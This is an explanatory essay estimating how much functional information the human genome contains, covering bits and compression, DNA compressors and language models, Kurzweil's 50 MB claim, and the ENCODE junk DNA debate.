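# How much functional information the human genome contains

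## Deciding what to count: storage, compressed length or function

The human genome is the complete set of DNA that a person carries. One copy is about 3.1 billion chemical letters long. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole copy takes about 775 megabytes. Most of those letters have no known use. Functional information covers only the sequence that must be as it is for the organism to work and reproduce, so it is a smaller quantity. Estimates of it range from a few megabytes to hundreds, and much of that spread arises because people use the same term for different quantities.

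Biologists want to know how much of the genome is functional because a mutation can help or harm only if it changes a letter that matters. The functional share of the genome is therefore roughly the share of mutations that can matter. AI forecasters are interested in the genome's information content because the genome holds whatever inherited instructions there are for building a brain that learns. One forecasting hypothesis, the "genome anchor", uses the genome's size in bytes as a guess at how many parameters (adjustable numbers in a neural network) a transformative AI model would need, so a hundredfold error in the byte count produces a hundredfold error in the parameter count.

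### What the genome contains

A DNA molecule is shaped like a twisted ladder. Each rung is a pair of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds: adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T). A always pairs with T, and C with G, so one side of the ladder determines the other. A rung therefore counts as a single letter, and geneticists often call the whole pair a base.

Human DNA comes in 23 long pieces called chromosomes. An egg or sperm carries one copy of each, which together make a haploid genome. Body cells are diploid, meaning they hold two copies, one from each parent, for a total of about 6.2 billion bases. The figures here are for one haploid genome, and a megabyte (MB) is one million bytes.

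The best-understood stretches are the protein-coding genes, of which humans have about 20,000. To make a protein, a cell first transcribes the gene, copying it into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. It then cuts long sections out of the RNA and translates the rest three letters at a time, with each triplet standing for one amino acid in the protein. *A genome owner's starter pack* (Pritchard, 2023) gives a median length of 27,000 bases for a gene but only 1,200 for the part that codes for protein. Coding sequence makes up about 1 percent of the genome.

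Regulatory DNA controls how much of each protein a cell makes, and it is the main reason a liver cell and a neuron behave so differently despite carrying the same genome. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short sequences near the start of a gene, or as far as a million bases away, and raise or lower the gene's rate of transcription. Pritchard estimates that regulatory sequence makes up perhaps 10 percent of the genome, but warns that the precise amount is uncertain.

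About two thirds of the genome is repetitive, and much of that is the remains of transposons, sequences that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. The most common, Alu, is 300 bases long and occurs about a million times. It makes up a tenth of the genome, ten times as much as all the protein-coding sequence. A few transposon copies have acquired a role in gene regulation, but most are inert. Transposons also explain much of the difference in genome size between species with similar numbers of genes. The axolotl, a salamander, has about as many genes as a human but ten times as much DNA.

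### Three senses of "bit"

In the simplest sense, a bit is a storage slot. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gives the example of a relay, a switch with two stable positions, which can store one bit. N such switches can store N bits, since together they have 2^N possible states. A base has four possible states, so it stores 2 bits, and four bases fill a byte. One haploid genome therefore has room for 3.1 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes. This figure depends only on the number of bases, so a genome consisting of 3.1 billion A's would fill the same 775 MB.

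Shannon's main subject was communication, for which he needed a second sense. He treated a message as one selected from a set of possible messages, and set its meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineer. A message that the source sends with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely messages carry more bits. Suppose a sender can transmit only one of two novels, each with probability 1/2. Either novel then carries 1 bit, however long it is, because the receiver can keep copies of both and needs to learn only which one was chosen. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) makes the same point with a two-message source.

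For DNA, the result then depends on which set of possible genomes one chooses. If the set is the genomes of living people, only the places where people differ add information. Dynomight (2025), in the popular essay *How Much Information is in DNA?*, sets the measure aside for this reason: the most important DNA often varies least, and a sequence that every human shares would score zero. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, met the same problem when he considered how much hereditary information is needed to reproduce a particular kind of cockroach. He noted that the logarithm of the number of all forms of life that exist or ever existed is under 100 bits, which he called ridiculously low.

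Kolmogorov instead measured the information in an individual object, without reference to a set. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. A string of 10,000 ones has very low complexity, because the program needs only the number 10,000 (14 bits) and an instruction to print a one that many times. A sequence of coin tosses usually has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) uses this counting argument to show that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount. For DNA, the cell acts as the computer, and estimates take its machinery as given. No program can compute the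 complexity of every string, so in practice people run a file compressor and treat the compressed size as an upper limit. Kolmogorov believed that his definition was in principle the correct one for hereditary information, but that a reliable estimate would be difficult to get.

Neither Shannon information nor Kolmogorov complexity measures usefulness. If a random number generator chooses the letters of a stretch of DNA 6,000 bases long, the stretch has about 12,000 bits of Shannon information, because the generator was equally likely to produce any sequence of that length. Its Kolmogorov complexity is almost certainly about 12,000 bits too, yet it has no function. Human chromosomes are capped by repeats of the sequence TTAGGG, which protect their ends and which a dividing cell cannot go without for long. A thousand copies of TTAGGG are also 6,000 bases long, but they have a Kolmogorov complexity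 of only a few dozen bits plus some fixed overhead, and almost no Shannon information, because everyone has the repeat in the same place.

Random mutations widen the mismatch between compressed length and function. A fresh Alu copy takes few bits to describe, since a compressor can point back to any of the million others. If one letter then mutates at random, the description must also specify its position (one of 300, 8.2 bits) and which of the three other letters replaced the original (1.6 bits). That adds about 10 bits, although the organism has gained nothing. One such mutation in each of a million copies adds about 1.2 MB.

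*Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) points out that ordinary random strings have maximal complexity but little or no information in the everyday sense. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a formal solution, which splits the description of a string into a structural part and a random part and counts only the structure as "meaningful". This would exclude the coin tosses but keep Alu, because its million copies are one of the most conspicuous regularities in the genome.

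Dynomight proposes a definition that accounts for usefulness: the shortest compressed DNA that would still produce a person with the same looks and abilities. This is close to what we want to know, but nobody can compute it because nobody knows which deletions and rearrangements a human embryo would tolerate. Estimators therefore work indirectly, first deciding which existing bases are functional and then counting the bits in those.

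### Two meanings of "function"

Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology*, trace much of the disagreement over what makes DNA functional to two definitions that philosophers of biology had already separated. Under the causal-role definition, a piece of DNA is functional if it takes part in some biochemical activity, whether or not that matters to survival. Under the selected-effect definition, it is functional if natural selection maintains it for what it does. The philosophers' favourite example is the heart. Pumping blood is a selected effect because it explains why animals have hearts, while the thumping noise is an effect that does not.

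The two definitions give different results for the genome's dead transposons. Most copies of one transposon, LINE-1, are broken and can no longer move. Navarro, Hoops and colleagues (2019), in *TeXP*, looked for LINE-1 sequence in RNA from thousands of human samples, and most of what they found appeared to come from families thought to have been inactive for millions of years. The amount of RNA from each family closely followed the number of bases the family occupies in the genome (a rank correlation of 0.94), as expected if the cell's copying enzyme starts at haphazard places and transcribes a little of everything. In 7,429 samples of healthy tissue, they attributed an average of 91.7 percent of the LINE-1 fragments to this background copying.

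Under the causal-role definition, a dead LINE-1 copy that serves as a template for RNA has a function. Under the selected-effect definition, it has one only if selection preserves it for that effect, and haphazard transcription is no evidence that selection does. Some copies may still qualify, because some RNAs work whatever their exact sequence, as *Non-coding RNA* notes, and in some places the act of transcription matters more than the RNA it produces. But it seems right to place the burden of proof on claims of function. Doolittle and Brunet (2017) argue in *On causal roles and selected effects* that a stretch of DNA isn't important just because it shows a kind of activity that important genes also show.

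All DNA with a selected effect also has a causal role, but much of the DNA with a causal role was never selected for it. Causal-role estimates of how much of a genome is functional are therefore higher than selected-effect estimates, often far higher. The best-known estimate, the ENCODE project's 80 percent, is based on causal roles. "Junk DNA" means DNA whose sequence has no selected-effect function, even if it is chemically active.

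The selected-effect definition needs adjusting before it can be used to count information. The strict version that Doolittle and Brunet use requires that selection once favoured the DNA for the effect it has now. Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo (2020), in *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, distinguish this from a "maintenance function", which DNA has if selection merely removes changes to it. A maintenance function is enough for counting information, because if selection removes every change to a base, that base has to be as it is, however it got there.

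The other adjustment concerns DNA that may be useful for its bulk. Some biologists suspect that the amount of DNA affects the size of the nucleus and the cell, or that long gene-free regions help to fold the chromosomes. If so, deleting this DNA could do harm even though scrambling its letters would not, and only its length would add to functional information.

### The choices in order

One formula then covers most of the estimate: bytes = bases × functional share × bits per functional base ÷ 8. With a share of 100 percent and 2 bits per base, it gives back 775 MB, and each 1 percent of the genome excluded from the functional share lowers the total by 7.75 MB. An estimator has to settle five questions, in this order.

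1. One copy of the genome or two? Counting both doubles the storage to 1.55 gigabytes. It adds very little information, because the copies from the two parents are nearly identical, and so most estimates use one.
2. All of the sequence, or only the functional part? Someone who wants to know how much disk space a genome takes up can stop at the first answer, perhaps after running a compressor, which on its own removes only about a quarter.
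3. Which test of function? One can look for biochemical activity, which detects causal roles, or for evolutionary constraint, meaning fewer changes to the sequence than mutation alone would produce, which is a sign of selected effects. No other choice moves the answer as much.
4. How many bits per functional base? Two is the ceiling, and many functional bases fall short of it. The triplets TGT and TGC both code for the amino acid cysteine, so the last letter is partly free. The transcription factor Oct1 prefers the sequence TTTGCAT, but only the final CAT appears in most of the places where it attaches.
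5. The whole body, or only the brain? Biologists have little reason to ask this. A forecaster who wants the specification of a learning system might wish to leave out the instructions for livers and skin, and could strike out a regulatory sequence that matters in the liver and has no effect in a neuron. The genes for copying DNA and assembling proteins are harder to assign, since neurons depend on them as much as any other cell does, and no measurement can settle whether to charge them to the brain.

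## Counting the bases and compressing the sequence

Nobody had published a human genome sequence without gaps until 2022, when the Telomere-to-Telomere (T2T) consortium published T2T-CHM13. Sequencing machines read DNA in pieces, and software joins the pieces where they overlap. A piece from a long repeat fits in many places, so the standard reference sequence, GRCh38, has gaps, where the letter N stands for each unknown base. The manual for deepTools, a software package for sequencing data, lists 2,913,022,398 known bases in GRCh38 (*Effective Genome Size*). T2T-CHM13 added nearly 200 million bases, according to UC Santa Cruz (2022). In *JARVIS2*, Pratas and Pinho (2023) count 3,117,292,120 bases in version 2.0 of T2T-CHM13.

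At 2 bits per base, the complete sequence takes 779,323,030 bytes, or 779 MB. The known part of GRCh38 takes 728 MB. The 775 MB quoted earlier comes from the same calculation with the length rounded to 3.1 billion bases.

Most other quoted sizes come from slightly different assumptions. The online DNA book at berthub.eu gives 750 MB, which is 3 billion bases at four bases per byte. A length of 3.2 billion bases gives 800 MB. Some computers count a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes and would show the 779 MB file as 743 MB. Figures of 3 GB or more are for plain text files, which use one byte per letter.

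The usual figure for a body cell is 1.5 GB. Dynomight adds up the chromosomes in a cell and gets 1.51 GB for a woman, who has two X's, and 1.49 GB for a man, whose Y is much shorter than an X. Doubling the T2T file's 779 MB gives 1.56 GB, which is a little too high because the file includes both an X and a Y, and an egg or sperm carries only one of them.

### How a DNA compressor works

A general-purpose program such as gzip replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. This works well on English, where words recur exactly. Pratas and Pinho report that gzip's output on the T2T genome is larger than 779 MB, so it does worse than packing four bases into a byte. DNA has plenty of repeats, but most of the copies have mutated, and many run backwards.

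Specialist programs predict the sequence one letter at a time, assigning probabilities to A, C, G and T before each letter. The simplest predictor, a context model, takes the last few letters and counts what followed them earlier in the sequence. If T has followed ACG half the time so far, T gets a probability of about one half. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, ran their program GeCo3 on the whole human genome with contexts of 3, 8, 13 and 19 letters. Only 64 three-letter contexts exist, so the program soon has good counts for all of them, but they predict weakly. There are 275 billion possible 19-letter contexts, about 90 times as many as the genome has bases. A 19-letter context that appears again is probably part of a repeat, so the letter that followed it last time is a good prediction for the next one.

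A mutation in the repeat would disrupt the next 19 contexts, since each contains the changed letter. GeCo3 therefore also has context models that tolerate substitutions. They build the context from the letters they predicted rather than the letters that occurred, and stop when wrong predictions become too frequent.

The JARVIS programs, from the same group, add repeat models. When the last dozen or so letters match an earlier place in the sequence, a repeat model points to that place and predicts that the next letter will be the same as it was there. Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024), in *JARVIS3*, set the probability of a match at

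(hits + 1) ÷ (hits + misses + 2)

where hits and misses are the pointer's successes and failures so far, and they divide the remaining probability equally among the other three letters. After 98 hits and no misses the expected letter has a probability of 99 percent. A random sequence of the genome's length would contain any given string of 12 letters almost 200 times by chance, so many pointers start out false, and the program drops a pointer that keeps missing.

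A program finds repeats that run backwards only if it is written to check for them. The two strands of DNA run in opposite directions, and by convention a sequence file records only one. A transposon inserted the other way round therefore appears in the file in reverse order, with each letter swapped for its partner. Silva, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *AlcoR*, give the example of ATGCTCG, which becomes CGAGCAT, a string that looks unrelated to the original.

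A small neural network then combines the predictions into one set of four probabilities, giving more weight to the models that have predicted well recently. Arithmetic coding then stores a letter of probability p in almost exactly log₂(1/p) bits on average. If all four letters are equally likely, each takes 2 bits. In the repeat with 98 hits, the expected letter takes about 0.015 bits and a mutated one 8.2 bits. The file size is the sum of these bits, so bits per base measures how badly the program predicts.

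The decompressor starts with the same blank models as the compressor and updates them on the letters it has recovered, so it makes the same predictions. The compressed file doesn't have to contain the models.

### Results without a reference

Pratas and Pinho ran a range of compression programs on the complete T2T sequence for a public benchmark from their group at Cobilab. The table converts their results from bits per base to megabytes. The gzip and JARVIS3 rows use figures from Hugging Face's *DNAGPT2*, the data sheet of a DNA language model.

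| Program | Type | Bits per base | Size | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | general | 2.022 | 788 MB | none |
| bzip2 or lzma, whichever is better | general | 1.658 | 646 MB | 17% |
| paq8l | general | 1.571 | 612 MB | 21% |
| MFCompress | DNA | 1.560 | 608 MB | 22% |
| nncp | general, neural network | 1.514 | 590 MB | 24% |
| GeCo3, tuned | DNA | 1.425 | 555 MB | 29% |
| JARVIS2 | DNA | 1.395 | 544 MB | 30% |
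| JARVIS3 | DNA | 1.384 | 539 MB | 31% |

Dynomight put the best saving from compression at around 25 percent and expected it to rise a bit. It is now 31 percent on the complete genome, partly because the stretches that the T2T consortium added are full of repeats. GeCo3 compressed an older human assembly to 561 MB, which is about 1.54 bits per base if that assembly had as many known bases as GRCh38. It compressed chromosome 4, which has about 190 million bases, to 37.56 MB, or 1.58 bits per base.

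The general-purpose program cmix, which also mixes predictions with neural networks, is missing from the table because it needs more than the 32 GB of memory that Pratas and Pinho allowed. It probably would not have produced the smallest output. In tests by Silva and colleagues, GeCo3's total output was 7.7 percent smaller than cmix's, and GeCo3 was about 100 times faster.

Progress has become slow. JARVIS3 beat the previous best entry on the human genome by about 4 MB. Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026), in *Hecate*, report 1.56 bits per byte on T2T-CHM13 for their best method, though they mainly aimed for speed. Their figure isn't strictly comparable because it is per byte of the original file, with its line breaks and capital letters. Someone may find a regularity that everyone has missed, but after three decades of work on DNA compression the upper limit is still above 500 MB.

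### DNA language models

A DNA language model predicts bases as the predictors in a compressor do, but it is trained on other sequences beforehand. Developers usually report its perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. A model that gives all four bases equal probability has a perplexity of 4. If the model predicts single bases, the base-2 logarithm of its perplexity is its bits per base. Dividing a loss in natural-log units by 0.693 converts it to bits.

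*Gene42* (2025) reports that HyenaDNA, a model from 2023, had a perplexity of 2.9 to 3 on long sequences. That is 1.54 to 1.58 bits per base, or roughly 600 to 620 MB for the genome, about the same as MFCompress (2014). For its own model, *Gene42* reports a perplexity of 1.61 on the training data, or 0.69 bits per base. Over the whole genome this would come to 268 MB, half the JARVIS3 result. However, a network can store parts of its training sequence in its parameters, in which case the bits missing from the compressed file are in the model instead.

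*DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides a fairer test. It combines small language models with an arithmetic coder to compress the T2T sequence. The models, called DNAGPT2, were trained on 32.5 billion bases from 135 genomes, ranging from bacteria to vertebrates. The best one reached 1.47 bits per base, or 573 MB, and ranked fourth in the Cobilab benchmark, ahead of every general-purpose program but behind the best specialist ones. It also did better than published models that process much longer stretches of DNA at a time, but those models differ from it in too many other ways for the comparison to show that long contexts are useless.

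Those 573 MB don't include the model, and decompressing the file requires all of the model's roughly 86 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take 172 MB, which raises the total to 745 MB and reduces the saving from 27 percent to 4 percent. Storing the parameters at lower precision would recover some of that saving. The model has to be counted by Kolmogorov's standard. The JARVIS programs start untrained, so their 539 MB is very nearly the total size.

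For the largest models, adding the model's size to that of the compressed sequence gives an absurd total. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion bases. At two bytes per parameter, Evo 2 takes up 80 GB, a hundred times as much as the genome. Its perplexity fell as the model grew and could take in longer sequences, but an average over all domains of life doesn't convert into a figure for human DNA. Brixi and colleagues also weighted the training towards genes and other functional elements, which is sensible for biology but makes the model less suited to compressing the human genome, since most of the genome lies outside those elements.

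These models probably gain so little over programs that start from nothing because DNA, outside its repeats, has few patterns that help predict it. Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, trained identical networks of 90 million parameters on English and on plant DNA to fill in hidden pieces of the sequence. There were 4,096 possible pieces, so a blind guess carries 12 bits of uncertainty. The English models' predictions were more than 10 bits away from a blind guess. With DNA cut into pieces of six letters, the distance was less than 1 bit, which leaves over 1.8 bits of uncertainty per base. This result is consistent with the compression results, but it doesn't set a limit for the human genome, because the networks were small and the DNA was from plants.

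### Storing only the differences

Claims that a genome compresses to a few megabytes refer to a different method, in which sender and receiver both keep a copy of a reference genome and the compressed file lists only where a particular person's genome differs from it. *Human Genomes as Email Attachments* (Christley et al., 2009) describes a program that reduced James Watson's genome to about 4 MB. *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (Laud, Menghani and Keralapura, 2020) reports a further 11 percent compression from the same program.

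It is easy to see why the files are so small. Suppose a fraction p of the letters differ, at random places. Szewczyk and Rahmann give the cost per base as

h(p) + p × log₂3

where h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)). The first term pays for the positions of the differences and the second for the choice among three replacement letters. If one letter in a thousand differs, the cost is 0.013 bits per base, or 5 MB for the genome. A fuller count, which includes insertions and deletions, puts the difference between a person and the reference at about 20 million bases, or 0.6 percent. The formula then gives 24 MB.

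Their own program did a little better, storing two recent human assemblies, each a single haploid copy, in 35.6 MB, or about 18 MB apiece. Many of the 20 million bases sit together in long insertions or deletions, and a long insertion needs only one recorded position. The 4 MB for Watson's genome is lower still, probably because sequencing at the time missed many of the larger differences.

The size of such a file depends on the reference. Silva and colleagues compressed the human genome to 5.19 percent of its plain-text size using a gorilla genome as the reference, which would be about 160 MB for the complete sequence. The same genome takes some 540 MB with no reference and 4 to 18 MB with another human genome as the reference, though this last size measures only how much people's genomes vary.

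A body cell has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, which differ about as much as copies from any two people. With reference-based compression, the second copy therefore adds roughly 18 MB to the 539 MB needed for the first.

### Kurzweil's 50 megabytes

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has long argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit into the genome. A hostile Gizmodo piece sets out the arithmetic, in which 3 billion base pairs make 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes (750 million before rounding up), which compression then reduces. In a reply to the biologist PZ Myers, quoted by Science 2.0, Kurzweil said that because the genome is massively redundant, lossless compression reduces it to "about 50 million bytes (down from 800 million bytes in the uncompressed genome)". In other talks, his figure ranged from 30 to 100 million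 bytes.

For lossless compression, the 50 MB figure is too low by a factor of about eleven. It would require 0.13 bits per base, and the best program uses 1.38. Kurzweil's favourite example of redundancy was Alu, which makes up only a tenth of the genome, so deleting every copy would save at most 78 MB. Even if all repeats took no space, the third of the genome that isn't repetitive would take about 260 MB at 2 bits per base. To reach 50 MB, a program would also have to compress that third to below 0.4 bits per base, and no result on any human sequence suggests this is possible.

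Repeats also take up space in the compressed file. If a tenth of the letters in an old transposon copy have changed at random, the formula for differences gives 0.63 bits per base, even when the program has the exact original sequence. At that rate, the repetitive two thirds of the genome would take more than 160 MB.

Critics in 2010 mostly attacked Kurzweil's inference from the genome to the brain and did not dispute the 50 MB figure. Lossless compression can't show that the functional part of the genome fits into 50 MB, because it has to keep the nonfunctional sequence too. A defender could say that Kurzweil meant only the functional part, which might well fit, but showing that it does would take biological evidence.

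### Why compressed length is the wrong measure of function

Random mutations in dead transposons lengthen a compressed file without adding any function, as the Alu example showed. Protein-coding and regulatory sequence together make up perhaps 11 percent of the genome, which is only 86 MB even at the full 2 bits per base. At least 450 of the 539 MB in JARVIS3's compressed file therefore describe the rest of the genome, much of which is transposons that have been collecting mutations for millions of years.

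Functional sequence doesn't compress well either. *Protein is incompressible*, a 1999 paper by Nevill-Manning and Witten cited by Szewczyk and Rahmann, found that considering more of the preceding amino acids in a protein soon stops improving predictions of the next one. Bacteria use nearly all of their DNA, and in the Hugging Face comparison JARVIS3 needed 1.71 bits per base for one bacterial genome, against 1.38 for the human genome. Treating compressibility as a sign of junk would correctly rank the human genome as having the larger share of junk, but for the wrong reason. The human genome compresses better because of its repeats, and junk with no recognisable similarity to other sequence takes as many bits per base as a gene.

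The genome has other indispensable repeats besides the TTAGGG caps on the chromosomes. The genes for the RNA parts of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, come in hundreds of nearly identical copies because a growing cell needs many ribosomes. A compressor stores one copy in full and the rest in very little space. The repeats at the centromeres, where the cell takes hold of its chromosomes when it divides, also compress well.

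Language models can help to find function through the probabilities they give to particular letters, rather than through the total number of bits. *Genomic Language Models* (Benegas, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which compares the probability a model gives to the actual letter with the probability it gives to a mutated one. A large drop suggests that the mutation does harm. Brixi and colleagues saw such drops in Evo 2 when they altered the triplets that mark the start of a gene.

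The method works best with more than one genome. Benegas and colleagues report that, for human DNA, scores from a model called the Nucleotide Transformer fell short of older methods. GPN-MSA, which also receives the corresponding sequence from other vertebrates, was among the best available. A letter that has stayed the same in mice, dogs and cows probably matters, but compressing a single human genome cannot reveal that it has stayed the same.

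## Testing function by biochemical activity: ENCODE and the junk DNA dispute

Researchers can look for functional DNA by comparing species or by studying what cells do with their DNA, such as which stretches they transcribe, which bind proteins and which they pack away. The largest project of the second kind is ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), which the US National Human Genome Research Institute launched in 2003. In 2012 the ENCODE consortium reported that it had assigned biochemical functions to 80 percent of the human genome. Many evolutionary biologists thought the functional share was nearer 10 percent, based on arguments that were by then 40 years old.

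### The case for junk DNA

The geneticist Susumu Ohno popularised the term "junk DNA" with his 1972 paper *So Much "Junk" DNA in Our Genome*. As Gallagher recounts in *Junk Worth Keeping*, Ohno argued that harmful mutations limit the number of genes a species can keep in working order to around 100,000. A typical human gene has 1,200 coding bases, so that many genes would fill only 4 percent of the genome. Ohno thought most of the rest was debris from failed gene duplications. After a gene is duplicated, one copy can keep functioning while mutations disable the other. In a second paper that year, he estimated that 90 percent of a mammal's genome was junk.

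Other evidence also suggested that most human DNA was junk. In the late 1960s biologists tested how much of it would pair with messenger RNA, the RNA that carries a gene's instructions to the protein-making machinery, and found that considerably less than 10 percent did. Ohno was wrong about where most of the junk came from, since by 1980 biologists had traced most of the repeats to transposons. But transposons can spread without benefiting their host, which supported his conclusion. Population geneticists could also explain why selection had not removed the junk. A few thousand useless bases barely reduce a large animal's fitness, and in a small population chance outweighs such small effects.

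The idea of junk DNA annoyed people, and Thomas Jukes, one of its proponents, warned Francis Crick in 1979 that geneticists would be angry "because they think that DNA is sacred". Biologists already recognized that some noncoding DNA was functional, although popular accounts often say they dismissed all of it as junk. David Comings, who wrote one of the fullest early cases for junk DNA in 1972, discussed noncoding genes and regulatory DNA in the same paper. The dispute is therefore about how many bases the functional noncoding pieces add up to, and finding one more such piece is no evidence against junk DNA.

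### What ENCODE measured

After a pilot project on 1 percent of the genome, the consortium studied the rest and published 30 papers at once in September 2012. The papers drew on 1,640 data sets, including experiments on 147 cell types. Four kinds of measurement matter most for the 80 percent figure.

- To find RNA copies, researchers extracted RNA from cells, sequenced it and matched it to the genome.
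- To find where proteins bind, they fixed the proteins to the DNA chemically, broke the DNA into fragments, pulled out one kind of protein with an antibody and sequenced the fragments attached to it.
- To find open chromatin (DNA that the cell has not packed away), they added an enzyme, DNase I, that cuts DNA where it lies exposed. A short uncut gap inside an exposed region is a "footprint", left by a protein that shielded the DNA.
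- To find histone marks, they used the antibody method again. Histones are the proteins that DNA winds around, and cells attach chemical tags to them. Some tags accompany active genes, while others accompany DNA that the cell keeps switched off.

The consortium counted a base if it took part in at least one of these RNA or chromatin events in at least one cell type. The counted bases made up 80.4 percent of the genome.

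A total built this way can only grow, because every new experiment adds bases and none removes any. Suppose each experiment marked a random 1 percent of the genome. After 160 independent experiments, the share with at least one mark would be 1 − 0.99^160, or about 80 percent. ENCODE's marks weren't random in this sense, and the consortium checked that its results were reproducible. But reproducibility doesn't rule out another kind of noise, because a useless stretch of DNA that happens to resemble a binding site will attract the same protein in every repeat of the experiment.

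### Where the 80 percent comes from

RNA accounts for most of the total. In the consortium's 2012 overview paper, RNA covered 62 percent of the genome and histone marks covered 56 percent, but the two overlapped heavily, so all the measurements other than RNA together added only about 18 percentage points to the RNA figure.

Two years later, *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014), written on behalf of ENCODE scientists, reported how much of the genome each type of signal covers. The share falls quickly as the evidence becomes more specific. The table adds the storage each share would need at 2 bits per base. The rows overlap, so their sum isn't meaningful.

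| Signal in at least one cell type | Share of genome | Size |
|---|---|---|
| RNA of any kind | over 75% | over 581 MB |
| Histone marks of repression | over 50% | over 388 MB |
| Histone marks of transcription in progress | about 33% | 258 MB |
| Histone marks of promoters or enhancers | about 20% | 155 MB |
| Open chromatin | about 15% | 116 MB |
| Regions where transcription factors bind | about 15% | 116 MB |
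| Bound sequence motifs and footprints, outside coding DNA | 11% | 85 MB |

(A promoter is the regulatory DNA at the start of a gene, and an enhancer is a more distant stretch that raises the gene's rate of transcription.)

The RNA row includes a lot of very rare RNA. For polyadenylated RNA, which carries the tail of A's that cells add to most finished messenger RNAs, Kellis and colleagues report that 70 percent of the coverage comes from RNAs present at less than about one copy per cell. The other RNA is probably even rarer. Some rare RNAs may work at very low levels or be plentiful in a few of the cells, but some stray transcripts are also to be expected, because a cell would need extensive proofreading to avoid making any.

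RNA coverage also includes introns, the long sections that a cell cuts out of an RNA before using it. The median protein-coding gene is 27,000 bases long, so 20,000 genes of that length would cover about a sixth of the genome. The real figure is higher because a few very long genes pull the average above the median. Only about 1 percent of the genome codes for protein. Some introns contain regulatory sequence, but the fact that a cell transcribes all 27,000 bases of a gene doesn't show that each base has to be a particular letter.

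The experiments behind the protein-binding rows mark regions of several hundred bases, although a transcription factor recognises only 6 to 15. The stretches that ENCODE's software labelled as enhancers have a median length of about 600 bases. If an enhancer of that length works through five binding sites of 10 bases each, the other 550 bases may be able to change without affecting its function. The bottom row of the table, which has the smallest figure, comes closer to counting only the bases that proteins touch.

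A cell benefits from repressing a dead transposon, but it wouldn't need to if the transposon weren't there. The transposon's sequence itself contributes nothing to the organism.

### The objections

In the best-known attack, *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013), Dan Graur and colleagues accused the consortium of using a causal-role definition of function but drawing conclusions that require a selected-effect definition. They also objected, as Doolittle and Brunet later did, to inferring function from activity, because DNA can be active without being functional. They pointed out that if activity were enough, the consortium could also have counted replication and reported that 100 percent of the genome is functional, since a dividing cell copies all of its DNA.

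The title refers to the decay of functions that selection doesn't maintain. Comparisons between species suggested that less than 10 percent of the genome was under constraint. If 80 percent was functional, mutations could accumulate in more than 70 percent of the genome for millions of years without damaging its functions. Graur and colleagues compared this to a television set that keeps working for a million years without repair. The argument is strong against functions that depend on the DNA's sequence, but weaker against those that depend only on its length.

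In *Is Junk DNA Bunk?* (2013), Ford Doolittle asked what would happen if someone ran ENCODE on animals with very different genome sizes, such as a pufferfish and a lungfish. If both had about the same number of active elements, most of the larger genome would have none. If the number rose in proportion to genome size, either a lungfish needs vastly more regulation than a pufferfish or the assays were measuring something other than function. Anyone who thinks nearly all human DNA is necessary faces the same problem, since an onion has about five times as much DNA.

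Sean Eddy objected in *The ENCODE Project: Missteps Overshadowing a Success* (2013) that the consortium had no negative control. He proposed putting a few million bases of random DNA into a human cell and running the same assays on it. He expected plenty of activity, because transcription factors recognise short sequences. A given 6-letter sequence should occur by chance about 757,000 times in 3.1 billion random letters, and twice as often counting both strands. Even a 10-letter sequence should occur about 5,900 times across both strands. Proteins could bind to these sites whenever the chromatin was open, even though most of the sites would play no part in controlling a gene.

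Eddy's control can be put as a formula. Suppose that a share f of the genome is functional and always active, and that the rest is active at some background rate b. The active share a is then

a = f + (1 − f) × b

which gives f = (a − b) ÷ (1 − b). With a at 80 percent and b at 60 percent, the functional share would be 50 percent. With b at 78 percent, it would be about 9 percent. A figure of 80 percent active is thus compatible with almost any functional share below 80 percent until someone has measured the background.

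### The defence

Kellis and colleagues replied that no single kind of evidence can define function. They distinguished three.

Genetic evidence comes from changing a piece of DNA and observing the effects. Biologists often treat it as the gold standard, but it is slow and misses effects that are small, that appear only in rare cells or circumstances, or that another piece of DNA can compensate for. Evolutionary evidence comes from comparing species. It requires no prior guess about what the DNA does, but it depends on aligning the sequences correctly and reveals almost none of the functions that only humans have. Biochemical evidence shows activity in a particular type of cell, but that activity can have no consequence. For example, the transcription factor GATA1 is critical at some enhancers in developing red blood cells, but it also occupies many sites where researchers can detect no enhancer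 activity.

Their best examples are three sites from the genes for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A search based on conservation alone would have missed two of them. The first site is an enhancer whose binding sites hardly differ between mammals, so all three kinds of evidence agree. The second works as an enhancer but shows almost no constraint across mammals. The third shows no activity in the usual enhancer tests, but it binds BCL11A, a protein that helps switch off the fetal form of haemoglobin in adults. This site also shows almost no constraint across mammals, partly because only primates silence the fetal genes in adulthood.

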